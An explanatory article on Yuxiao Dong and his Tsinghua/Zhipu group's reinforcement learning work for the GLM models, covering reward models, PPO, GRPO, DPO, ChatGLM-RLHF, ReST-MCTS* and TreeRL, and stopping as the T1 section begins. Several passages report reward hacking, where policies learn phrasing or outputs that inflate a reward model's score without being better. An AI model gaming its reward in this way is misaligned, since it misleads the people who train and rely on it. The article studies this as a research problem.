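# Yuxiao Dong's Work on Human Feedback and Reasoning Reinforcement Learning for the GLM Models

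## Who Yuxiao Dong is and how the GLM models are trained

Yuxiao Dong is an associate professor of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He is a senior co-author of much of the research behind GLM, a family of language models that Tsinghua develops with the company Zhipu AI. Dong and his co-authors first trained ChatGLM, the family's chatbot line, on human judgements of its answers. After finding that method limited, they turned to rewards for answers that a program can check. GLM-5.2 later became the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark, as Shen reported in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (2026). Zhipu launched its successor, GLM-5.3, in August 2026, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026).

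### Career and role

Dong received his doctorate from the University of Notre Dame in 2017 and worked at Microsoft Research in Redmond and at Meta AI before moving to Tsinghua University. He belongs to the university's Knowledge Engineering Group, according to his department profile, *Yuxiao DONG*.

His first field was machine learning on graphs, which are data about things and the links between them, such as papers and the people who wrote them. Two of his best-known joint projects, metapath2vec and the Heterogeneous Graph Transformer, handle graphs that mix several types of things. NetMF showed that several popular methods for representing a network as numbers amount to factorizing a matrix. GraphMAE hides part of the information in a graph and trains a neural network to restore it, which is close to how the GLM models learn from text. Dong lists Facebook, Microsoft and Tencent among the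 companies that used this graph work. Zhenyu Hou, his doctoral student since 2021, also moved from graphs to language models, working first on GraphMAE and later on reinforcement learning for language models.

The group's first very large language model was GLM-130B. Its main training run lasted from 6 May to 3 July 2022, according to Dong's 2023 talk on the path from GLM-130B to ChatGLM, *从千亿模型 GLM-130B到ChatGLM的一点尝试*. The model has 130 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 400 billion tokens, or word fragments, half of them Chinese and half English. OpenAI's GPT-3, which Dong compared it with, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 predicts each token from the text before it, whereas GLM-130B fills in blanks. Training removes stretches of a text, and the model regenerates them token by token, using the surrounding words on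 both sides. The team spent much of its effort keeping such a large run stable. For example, some intermediate values grew too large for the 16-bit numbers that make training fast, so the team did that part of the calculation in 32 bits.

The team built ChatGLM on GLM-130B and opened it to test users on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4. Later that year, the team released AgentBench, a test of how well language models act on their own in environments such as an operating system, a database or a shopping site. Dong reported in *The GLM LLMs* that it covered 25 models and eight environments at its release. He also noted that CodeGeeX2, a GLM model with extra training on code, did better than plain ChatGLM2, and asked whether code was the key to acting as an agent.

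On these papers, Dong's name is usually at or near the end of the author list, where computer scientists put the people who supervised the work. The technical report *GLM-5* (February 2026) lists him as one of six advisers. Hou is one of its seven technical leads, and several more of Dong's students are listed among the core contributors. Author lists do not show who designed which experiment, so credit for the findings belongs to each team as a whole.

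### Tsinghua and Zhipu

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua in 2019 and still has ties to the university. Tang Jie founded the company, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* introduced him as both Zhipu's chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor, and he is listed first among the advisers on GLM-5. The company had over 400 employees by August 2023, Zhang wrote in *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM* (2023). It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to NetEase's *智谱创始人唐杰透露:原生多模态模型将在数月内上线*.

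In the acknowledgements of his 2023 talk, Dong thanked his own group, Zhipu and two other Tsinghua laboratories for techniques. He also thanked two providers of computing power: a supercomputing centre in Jinan, where GLM-130B was trained, and Zhipu, which provided the machines for ChatGLM. In 2023 the models were released under the online account THUDM, a Tsinghua name. GLM-5 was released under an account named for Z.ai, a change that AI Proem describes as a rebrand.

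Dong's own position is a little less clear. His homepage lists only the Tsinghua post and says that joint work "has been transferred into several open-sourced LLMs and products". Tech Buzz China's *DONG Yuxiao (董昱潇)* (2026) places him at both Tsinghua and Zhipu and calls him a "senior collaborator on GLM models". Either way, a paper from this group about a GLM model is partly a company's account of its own product, so its comparisons with rival models deserve caution.

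### What Dong has said in public

Most of what Dong himself has said comes from talks in 2023. He compared making a chatbot to growing up, with pretraining as reading, fine-tuning on instructions as education, and reinforcement learning from human feedback as fitting into society. The comparison is a rough teaching device, but it reflects the group's approach at the time, which used human feedback last, to shape the model's conduct after it had acquired knowledge.

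He also told audiences that the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed "our" research on large models to be a generation behind, without specifying whether "our" meant his group or China. He repeated this sentence in several talks that year, including *ChatGLM* (2023). Dong was optimistic about scale ("A sufficiently-trained LLM could be more powerful than we ever thought") and wanted models to learn by interacting with users and with environments such as the web. In one talk, he compared the growth of models to that of the human brain and added words such as "Morality" and "Consciousness" to the picture, with a disclaimer below that he was no expert on the topic.

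The talks include measurements of bias and toxic language in GLM-130B. Dong lists no talk with AI safety or risk in its title, and no interview or post by him on the subject has turned up. This doesn't show what he thinks about it.

### From pretraining to a reward model

One of Dong's slides has a question that is a useful example for following the training. If apples cost 10 yuan per jin (half a kilogram) and watermelon costs 5, how much do two jin of apples and three jin of watermelon cost? Dong gave this question to two GLM models of different sizes. One model's answer was 2×10 + 3×5 = 35, and the other's was 30.

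Pretraining comes first and trains a model to predict text. After this stage, the model may well be able to do the arithmetic in the problem, but it may still respond with another exercise about fruit, because one exercise often follows another on a worksheet.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains this text predictor to answer prompts. Trainers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to give each successive token of those answers a higher probability, so it learns by imitation. Someone has to supply every answer, and SFT treats that one answer as the target even when many others would be just as good.

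Comparing answers is easier than writing them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces two answers to one prompt and a person picks the better one. For the fruit question, one answer might show the two multiplications and the sum, and the other might give only "35". Many people would choose the first, but some would choose the second because it is short. The resulting preference pair doesn't record why the person chose one answer over the other.

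A reward model then learns to predict such choices. It is usually a language model that has been altered to put out a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. Training lowers this loss over many thousands of pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the predicted probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.70, and training would raise the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

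The formula uses only the difference between answers' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change nothing, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning on its own and is little help in comparing an answer with answers to other prompts. The reward model also learns whatever influenced the people who chose between the answers, whether that was the arithmetic or the tone.

### Training the policy

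The language model that learns from these scores is called the policy model, or policy. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without safeguards, this process tends to go wrong because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers. A policy that moves far outside that range can produce odd texts that score well but are useless to readers, which researchers call reward hacking.

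The usual protection is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The policy maximizes, on average over prompts and its own answers,

reward − β × KL( policy ‖ reference )

where the reference is normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The penalty is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's. If the policy gives an answer a probability of 0.20 and the reference gave it 0.05, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.39. With β at 0.1, that answer has to earn about 0.14 more reward to be worth the move. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point and a small one lets it roam. How much protection is worth having depends on how far one trusts the reward, and the GLM-5 team dropped the penalty from its reasoning stage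 to speed up improvement.

Three training methods are common in this field. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples a complete attempt from the policy, known as a rollout, and compares its reward with the expected reward. The expected reward comes from a value model, a second network that estimates the final reward from a partial answer. The difference between the actual and expected reward is the advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO also limits each update. With the common setting of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding further increases once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely than it was when the policy generated it. PPO works, but training a value model alongside a large policy takes a lot of compute, and the value model's estimates can be poor.

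Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does away with the value model. It samples several answers to one prompt and compares them with each other:

advantage of answer i = ( reward i − mean reward of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the policy tries the fruit question four times and gets the right answer, 35, once. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Problems that are far too easy or far too hard therefore waste computing time. *GLM-5* uses this formula with groups of 32.

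Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and the sampling. It trains the policy straight on the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log-ratio(preferred) − log-ratio(rejected) ] )

The log-ratio of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The DPO loss is the earlier reward-model loss with the reward replaced by β times the log-ratio. This works because, for the best possible policy under the KL-penalized objective, the two differ by a constant that depends only on the prompt, and the constant cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. DPO is simple and takes little compute, but in its basic form it learns from a fixed set of pairs, which become less like the answers the policy would write as the policy changes.

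### Scoring answers or steps

With any reinforcement learning method, a team must decide what to reward. An outcome reward is a single score for the whole answer. It can come from a reward model for human preferences or from a program that compares the last number in the answer with 35. The program's score is a checkable reward, which requires a known solution or a test to run, but no learned model of what people like.

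A process reward scores each step of a rollout, while an outcome reward scores only the final answer. Suppose the problem is 2×10 + 3×5. If a rollout computes 2×10 = 20 and 3×5 = 10, then adds them to get 30, an outcome reward marks the whole rollout wrong, including the correct first step. A process reward marks only the second step wrong, so the training signal shows where the mistake is. If another rollout computes 2×10 = 25 and 3×5 = 10, the two errors cancel and it reaches the correct answer, 35. It gets the full outcome reward, but a good process reward would catch both errors.

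Having people judge the steps is slow and expensive. A model trained to judge them instead also makes errors, which a policy can learn to exploit just as it exploits those of a preference model. Checking a final answer takes much less work, but many requests to a chatbot, such as how to word a letter of condolence, have no known solution to check against.

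## Training ChatGLM on human preferences: biased rewards, forgetting and limited gains

Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) described in *ChatGLM-RLHF* how they trained ChatGLM on human preferences and put the resulting models into the public chatbot and its phone apps. The paper appeared in April 2024, with Dong as the last of eleven authors. Much of it deals with problems the team ran into.

The team trained the reward model on 221,866 comparisons. For each one, an annotator chose the better of two answers to a prompt, considering both helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness included accuracy, logic and doing everything the prompt asked, and annotators also marked down bad grammar and unneeded mixing of Chinese and English. Safety meant avoiding harmful or toxic content and, more broadly, anything that might "provoke controversy". The reward model learned only from the overall choice, not from whether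 helpfulness or safety had decided it. The team removed prompts that had no clear intention or no possible answer, such as a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number.

### Length bias and unstable scores

People tend to prefer longer, well-structured answers, so a reward model can predict many of their choices from length alone. To counter this, the team sorted the pairs of answers into buckets by their difference in length, then balanced each bucket so that the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. Suppose 1,000 pairs differ by 50 to 100 tokens and annotators chose the longer answer in 700 of them. Dropping 400 of those 700 would leave 300 pairs of each kind, so length alone would no longer predict the choice in that bucket.

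The authors point out that narrower buckets remove more of the bias. But balancing the whole dataset can still hide opposite length biases in different tasks. If annotators prefer long stories and short solutions to arithmetic problems, these preferences cancel out in the overall count, and the reward model can learn both. The method also doesn't correct for bias related to headings and bullet points.

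The reward model's scores also swung widely during training. The usual loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so both can drift up or down together. To limit this, the team added a penalty equal to the sum of the two squared scores. For a gap of 1.5, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give a penalty of 4.25, while 0.75 and −0.75 give 1.125. The penalty therefore pulls both scores towards zero, but it also shrinks the gap somewhat.

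### Subtracting the reward of a reference answer

Even after these steps, typical scores differed a lot from one task to another. The team dealt with this by generating one reference answer to each prompt before training and subtracting its score from the score of every new answer:

reward = r(prompt, new answer) − r(prompt, reference answer) − KL penalty

Take two prompts, one asking for a poem and one asking the fruit question from earlier. Leaving out the KL penalty, the scores might look like this:

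| Prompt | Answer | Raw score | Reference score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | better | 3.4 | 3.0 | +0.4 |
| Poem | worse | 2.6 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Fruit | better | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Fruit | worse | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Training on raw scores would make the worse poem more likely and the better answer about fruit less likely. After the subtraction, training makes the better answer to each prompt more likely.

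On average, though, the raw scores would lead to the same place. Reinforcement learning changes the policy along the policy gradient, which for one prompt x is the average, over the policy's own answers y, of

( r(x, y) − b(x) ) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability of the answer, ∇ is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises what follows it fastest, and b(x) is a baseline, such as the reference answer's score. The baseline's contribution to the average is

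b(x) × Σ π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x) = b(x) × Σ ∇π(y | x) = b(x) × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so raising some must lower others by the same total. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) sets out this result and traces it to work by Williams in 1992. The result holds as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the answer being scored, and the team had fixed its reference answers in advance.

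Subtracting the baseline reduces the variance of the gradient without changing its average. Suppose the policy chooses between the two poems with equal probability, and one parameter controls the choice. The term ∇ log π is then 0.5 for the better poem and −0.5 for the worse one. With raw scores, the better poem gives a gradient of 3.4 × 0.5 = 1.7, and the worse one gives 2.6 × (−0.5) = −1.3. The average is 0.2, but the gradient from the worse poem has the wrong sign. With the baseline of 3.0, both samples give exactly 0.2.

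A real model has far more possible answers, and one reference answer is a rough baseline. If the reference answer is poor, nearly every new answer to that prompt gets a positive reward. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) derived the baseline with the lowest variance, which under a simplifying assumption is an average reward that gives longer answers more weight. Dong's group later switched to comparing several answers to the same prompt, and also normalized rewards in its reasoning model, T1.

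PPO adds a value model and limits on each update, so the proof doesn't apply to it exactly. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) showed that PPO can produce different policies from two reward models that rank all answers identically, so removing an arbitrary shift can help in practice. The ChatGLM team cites their paper, *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, for a similar idea.

The paper's test of the subtraction is weak. The team trained the 32B model with and without it, and rewards rose in a similar way in both runs. The run with the subtraction started near zero by definition, because the first new answers come from almost the same model as the reference answers. The team also reports that KL divergence rose much less in the run without the subtraction, "as expected". This is odd, because the subtraction was meant to stabilize training. Either the sentence has the two runs the wrong way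 round or the subtraction let the policy drift further. The paper gives no test scores for the two runs, so it doesn't show whether the subtraction improved the answers.

Score differences between prompts aren't pure noise, either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, subtracted the average score of several reference answers from the scores of six reward models, then used the results to pick the top 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts. These answers were 0.07 to 0.33 points less helpful, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those picked with raw scores. This would matter to a team that used such scores to choose training data, but it doesn't count against the subtraction in policy training, where only answers to the same prompt are compared.

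### Capability forgetting

After SFT, the model answered "who are you?" by calling itself ChatGLM, but after reinforcement learning it called itself "an AI assistant". It also sometimes wrote invalid JSON, a data format in which one missing bracket can make the output unreadable to another program. Hou and colleagues call this capability forgetting and suggest that it happened because the two stages used different prompts and the reward model missed such fine details.

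The KL penalty should discourage changes like these, but it can be too small to prevent them. If the probability of writing a required bracket falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the KL divergence at that point is about 0.43, which lowers the reward by only 0.04 when β is 0.1. A slightly more pleasing style could easily offset that, even though a fifth of the outputs would now be broken.

The team's remedy was to continue some supervised training during reinforcement learning. Each training step included a small number of human-annotated examples for particular tasks, with the loss

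loss = reinforcement learning loss − β × Σ log π( example answer | prompt )

If the model gives the name "ChatGLM" a probability of 0.2 where it appears in the example, that token adds 1.61 to the sum of losses before weighting. At a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11. This loss directly trains the model to keep the name, regardless of how the reward model scores it.

The approach is sensible, but it protects only behaviour that the team has collected examples of. The paper doesn't include a run without the added loss or a count of invalid JSON before and after, so readers can't tell how well it worked. The GLM-5 team later addressed the same problem with distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

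### How much ChatGLM improved

The team tested its models on AlignBench, a set of 683 open-ended questions in Chinese. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10 using a reference answer.

| Model | AlignBench score | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM 6B, SFT | 4.58 | 255 |
| ChatGLM 6B, DPO | 4.80 | 428 |
| ChatGLM 6B, PPO | 4.90 | 237 |
| ChatGLM 32B, SFT | 6.37 | 306 |
| ChatGLM 32B, DPO | 6.68 | 411 |
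| ChatGLM 32B, PPO | 6.75 | 380 |

PPO and DPO both helped, but PPO scored only 0.07 higher than DPO at 32B. PPO needed at least eight servers, each with eight A100 chips, for two to three days.

People then compared the 32B models before and after PPO on 400 Chinese prompts. The PPO model won 30% of the comparisons, the SFT model won 15%, and 55% were ties. The abstract's "15% more wins" is the difference between the two win rates. Annotators were told to declare ties generously, so a win should mean a clear advantage. The PPO model won 40% to 8% in creative writing and 42% to 16% in role-play. In mathematics it won 16% to 14%, a difference of one prompt out of 50.

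The authors conclude that human preferences reward style and format more than hard thinking. The human comparison fits this conclusion better than the AlignBench results do. The 32B model's mathematics score barely changed under PPO, from 5.87 to 5.85, but its logic score rose by 0.60, more than the 0.47 it gained in writing. The 6B model gained 0.86 in mathematics and lost a little in logic. I distrust the smaller differences because each category has so few questions and there were no repeated runs.

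PPO also made the 32B model's answers about a quarter longer, and the authors accept that GPT-4's preference for long answers may explain part of the gain in writing. This is a serious concern because *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that PPO with a reward for length alone did about as well as PPO with an ordinary reward model, with win rates of 56% versus 58% on one dataset and 64% versus 63% on another. The 6B results are some evidence that length doesn't explain all of the improvement, since PPO raised that model's score while shortening its answers. Better reward models may also reduce the problem. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 7B reward model raised scores mainly by lengthening answers, whereas a 72B one kept lengths much steadier and gave better results.

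ChatGLM's 32B reward model matched human preferences on 65% of test pairs and the 6B version on 59%, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy on the training pairs was only 68% and 64% respectively, so the models hadn't just memorized their data. Many of the human choices were probably inconsistent or very hard to predict. Accuracy on fixed pairs is also an imperfect measure of a reward model's usefulness. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with successive versions of one reward model, and a version with 79.2% accuracy gave better results than a later one with 82.3%.

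Safety is the largest gap in the evidence. The authors write that their method makes answers safer, and annotators considered safety when choosing between answers. But none of the eight categories in AlignBench or the eight in the human comparison is about safety, and the paper reports no separate safety test, so its results don't show how PPO affected ChatGLM's safety.

### Whether more computing power helps

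Eight months later, the group tested whether scaling up this method would improve results much. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models, with policies of 9B to 200B parameters. Their reward model learned from human preferences and from answers to mathematics and programming problems labelled right or wrong. The study is therefore about learned rewards in general, and most of its tests measure reasoning.

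Training can use more compute by sampling more answers to each prompt. Going from one answer to four usually brought most of the benefit, and the authors recommend four or eight. With a 9B reward model, PPO raised the 9B policy's average on five tests from 50.7 to 52.3 with four answers per prompt and to 53.0 with 16. With a 32B reward model, the average was 53.5 with four answers and 53.6 with 16. Replacing PPO with GRPO made little difference to the scores.

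Longer training didn't help much either. The team collected over 200,000 prompts, and the reward rose steadily as the policy trained on them. But scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose quickly at first and then almost stopped improving.

The training, rather than the reward, may be partly to blame. When the team sampled many answers from a model and kept the one the reward model rated highest, scores improved far more than they did with PPO. The reward model could evidently identify good answers that PPO did not train the policy to write.

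More preference data has its own limits. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule by which the achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min( log M, K )

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. The rule fitted their experiments closely, although a large reward model stood in for people. If the KL limit isn't what holds the policy back, doubling ChatGLM's 221,866 comparisons would add less than 3% to the gain.

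Hou and colleagues found that, for a given number of examples, a reward model learned more from many different questions than from many solutions to the same few. They also tried process rewards, automatically labelling each step of a mathematical solution by how often fresh attempts from that point reached the right answer. The resulting reward model was better than an outcome reward model at picking solutions to mathematics problems, but its results were mixed on science questions and programming, where it had no step labels. The team didn't train a policy with this reward model.

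### Why larger models gained less

With a 32B reward model, the average gain on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9B to 200B parameters. If this holds generally, the method helps least with the largest models, which are also the most important.

A stronger model has fewer errors left to fix, which could account for some of the drop. The 9B model started at an average of about 32% on these three tests, so its gain of 4.4 points removed around 6.5% of its errors. The 200B model would have had to start at about 71% for its gain of 1.9 points to remove the same share. The paper doesn't give the 200B model's starting scores, but 71% would have been very high for such difficult tests in late 2024. I suspect that having fewer errors to fix explains only part of the drop.

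The fixed reward model is another possible cause, since a 32B reward model may miss the subtler mistakes of a 200B policy. But the gains also shrank with policy size when the team used a 200B reward model, so the reward model's size can't be the whole explanation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also suggests this. It used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained 1.2B and 6B policies against smaller reward models. The larger policy gained less, but it didn't exploit the reward model's errors any more than the smaller one did.

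Newer results suggest that the pattern depends on the reward. Raychev and colleagues found that larger story-writing policies reached higher ratings when the judge gave only a verdict. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the 8B policy peaked at around step 130 and then declined, while the 4B policy peaked at around step 320. Using a larger judge could help even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), where the reward was for completing a task, 7B models learned faster than 1.5B and 3B models and reached higher final success rates. Both studies used much smaller models than the GLM team did, and a higher final score doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain.

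### ByteDance's attempt to get past the plateau

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, encountered a similar limit. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million new prompts to an original one million and saw no improvement. Test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then fell.

The team's reward model scored about 90% of the answers to the new prompts above the reference answers, which were supposed to be correct or at least very good. When the researchers read them, they found that many were worse than the references and contained phrasing that inflated their scores. This reward hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

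They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, where the policy had more to learn and had done less reward hacking. They also put mathematics and programming early in training. Together, these changes raised the larger model's overall score on a hard test set from 34.0 to 35.4, and its score from human judges from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results.

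This is consistent with the GLM study's finding that more prompts alone achieve little, but shows that choosing better prompts can still help. The improvement was about as large for a model with roughly 150B parameters as for one with 25B. That doesn't contradict the GLM result on policy size, because ByteDance compared its new recipe with ordinary PPO, whereas the GLM team compared reinforcement learning with SFT.

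How long training remained useful depended on the kind of reward. On tasks where a reward model scored answers without a known answer to compare them against, ByteDance's test scores peaked at around step 2,100. When the reward model had a known answer, scores rose until about step 2,800. On tasks where a program checked the result, for example by running the model's code, scores kept improving throughout training.

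## Training models to reason: step-by-step rewards in ReST-MCTS* and exploration in T1

A program that checks final answers is harder to exploit than a model of human preferences, but it can still reward bad reasoning, as when two wrong multiplications in the fruit problem add up to the right total. In self-training, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program keeps those with the right final answer, and the team fine-tunes the model on them. The program also keeps solutions that reach the right answer by luck, so the model learns to imitate their mistakes.

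ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, June 2024) was an attempt to fix this by scoring every step. Dong was one of the paper's three corresponding authors.

### Searching a tree of steps

ReST-MCTS* uses two models. One, the policy, writes the next step of a solution. The other, the value model, estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how close a partial solution is to a correct answer. The partial solutions form a tree, with a branch for each possible next step. ReST-MCTS* adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used to choose its moves.

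Each round of the search starts at the problem statement and moves down the tree, always to the next node with the highest

value + ε × √( ln(visits to parent) / visits to node )

The second term favours nodes that the search has rarely visited. When the search reaches the end of a branch, the policy writes three candidate next steps. The search follows the most promising one for two more steps, averages the best value it finds there with the value model's first estimate, and updates the values of the nodes above. It stops when a partial solution scores 0.9, or after 50 rounds.

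ReST-MCTS* labels the reasoning steps automatically, without human annotators. After searching for solutions to a problem with a known answer, the program discards unfinished branches and checks the final answers of the rest. It labels a step correct if at least one branch through that step ends in the known answer.

These labels are cheap to produce but don't fully remove the original flaw. The false step 2×10 = 25 lies on a branch that ends in 35, so the program would label it correct. It would also label a sound step wrong if the policy never reached the right answer from there. A longer search gives the policy more chances to reach the right answer from a sound step, but also to reach it by luck after a bad one. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar criticism of step labels estimated by sampling, and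 add that they take a lot of computing power.

### What a partial solution is worth

The value after step k depends on the value before it and on the step's weighted reward, w:

v_k = max( v_(k−1) + w_k, 0 )

w_k = (1 − v_(k−1)) / (m_k + 1) × (1 − 2r_k)

Here m is the number of steps still needed to reach the answer. The paper's notation for r is easy to misread, because r = 0 means that the step is correct and r = 1 that it is wrong. For a problem that takes three steps, the values are:

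| Step | m | r | w | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step, correct | 2 | 0 | +1/3 | 1/3 |
| Second step, correct | 1 | 0 | +1/3 | 2/3 |
| Third step, correct | 0 | 0 | +1/3 | 1 |
| Second step, wrong | 2 | 1 | −2/9 | 1/9 |

A wrong second step brings the solution no closer to the answer, so m stays at 2. The weighted reward is then −(2/3)/3, and the value drops from 1/3 to 1/9.

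Because the value combines correctness with progress, a partial solution with a wrong step can score higher than a shorter one with no errors. For example, two correct steps followed by a wrong one have a value of 1/2, while a single correct step has a value of 1/3. The higher score is too high unless the policy can notice and repair its mistake, which would leave it one step from the answer.

The team trained the first value model on mathematics problems and worked solutions to 11,554 science questions. For the science questions, a weak model, ChatGLM2, wrote alternative steps, which the team assumed were wrong. The value model's predictions were within 0.1 of the target value on 69.3% of test samples.

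The policy and the value model then improve each other. The policy searches for solutions to new problems with the value model's guidance, and the team fine-tunes the policy on the solutions that reach the right answer. The search trees also supply new step values for training the value model. The next round of search uses both updated models.

### Small and uneven gains

The team ran two rounds with three models and compared the method with two other forms of self-training. ReST-EM keeps solutions with correct final answers, and Self-Rewarding has the model score its own solutions. These are the scores of ReST-MCTS* on MATH, the set of competition problems:

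| Model | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.76 | 31.42 | 34.28 |
| Mistral-7B (MetaMATH) | 29.34 | 31.06 | 24.40 |
| SciGLM-6B | 25.18 | 24.86 | 23.90 |

After two rounds, scoring the steps put Llama less than a point ahead of the alternatives, ReST-EM (33.52) and Self-Rewarding (33.89). The starting score of 20.76 came from a prompt without examples. Adding a few worked examples raised the untrained model to 30.00, about two-thirds of the way to the final result.

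The other two models ended with lower scores on MATH than they started with, although most of the training problems were mathematical. ReST-MCTS* reports that all three models kept improving, which is true of their average scores across MATH and two other tests, but not of MATH alone.

Tree search improved question answering more than it improved training. In one comparison on MATH, it answered 41.5% of questions correctly, compared with 37.0% for choosing the most common of several independent answers. Tree search took 108 seconds per question, while the other method took 41.

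### DeepSeek's failed attempts

Seven months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model trained mainly on checkable rewards. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school math competition. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company listed process rewards and tree search among its unsuccessful attempts.

DeepSeek had three objections to process rewards. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to tell whether a given step is correct. A learned model of step quality also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up with the policy complicates the process. DeepSeek also found tree search difficult to scale, because a language model has far more possible continuations than a chess player has moves, and limiting the search can leave the model stuck with a mediocre solution. The search also depends on a good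 value model, which DeepSeek found hard to train.

This is useful evidence, but DeepSeek gives no scores for these attempts and says its failures don't show that the methods can't work. *rStar-Math* is a possible counterexample. It combined tree search with a model trained to tell more promising lines of reasoning from less promising ones, as *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. DeepSeek also found that process rewards are good at ranking finished answers and that tree search can help at answer time, which fits the results of ReST-MCTS*. Hacking is still a concern in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes process rewards as giving denser feedback than outcome rewards but being easier to hack if badly specified.

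### TreeRL: step rewards without a reward model

In June 2025, Dong's group responded to the reward-hacking objection with *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It calculates step rewards directly from the current policy's own attempts, so it has no learned model of step quality to exploit or retrain.

The policy first writes six complete answers to a problem. In each one, the program finds the two tokens to which the policy gave the lowest probability, leaving out those near the end. The policy then writes two new endings from each of these points. Each original answer and its four variants form a tree, giving 30 answers in total. Because the new endings reuse the text before the fork, generating the 30 answers takes about as many tokens as generating 16 separate ones. A step is the text between two forks, so the team doesn't have to define steps in advance.

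The value V of a step is the share of answers passing through it that turn out to be correct. Its reward is

[ (V − V of all answers) + (V − V of the previous step) ] / √n

where n is the number of answers that pass through the step. Suppose 9 of the 30 answers are correct, and so are 2 of the 5 in one tree. If 3 answers pass through the next step and 2 of them are correct, V is 0.67. The reward is (0.37 + 0.27)/√3, or about 0.37. Dividing by √n keeps training from giving too much weight to text that many answers share.

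With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, TreeRL averaged 44.5 on six mathematics and programming tests, compared with 41.6 for ordinary reinforcement learning with separately generated answers. With GLM-4-9B, the averages were 29.3 and 27.2.

However, TreeRL also trained on nearly twice as many answers. When the team used only 16 of the 30, the Qwen model's average fell by 3.2 points, to roughly the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. Much of the advantage may therefore come from getting more training answers out of the same number of tokens. The paper doesn't include a run with all 30 answers and a reward only for the final result, which would have shown how much the step rewards added. Tree search also roughly doubled generation time.

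TreeRL addresses the objection about learned reward models better than the objection about judging steps, because it still treats a step as good if it tends to lead to the right answer, whether or not the step is valid. Researchers have continued to work on tree search, and *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) cites TreeRL alongside several newer methods. Fan and colleagues instead trained a model to check steps by rewarding it only for predicting whether the final answer was right. Their 4B model did well on a test of finding errors in reasoning after training on just 3,200 solutions.

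### T1: more exploration, simpler rewards

In January 2025, between these two projects on step rewards, the group tried a simpler method. In *T1*, Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) rewarded only final answers and focused on making the policy try more approaches. Their earlier study, *Does RLHF Scale?*, had found that reinforcement learning brought only modest gains in reasoning.

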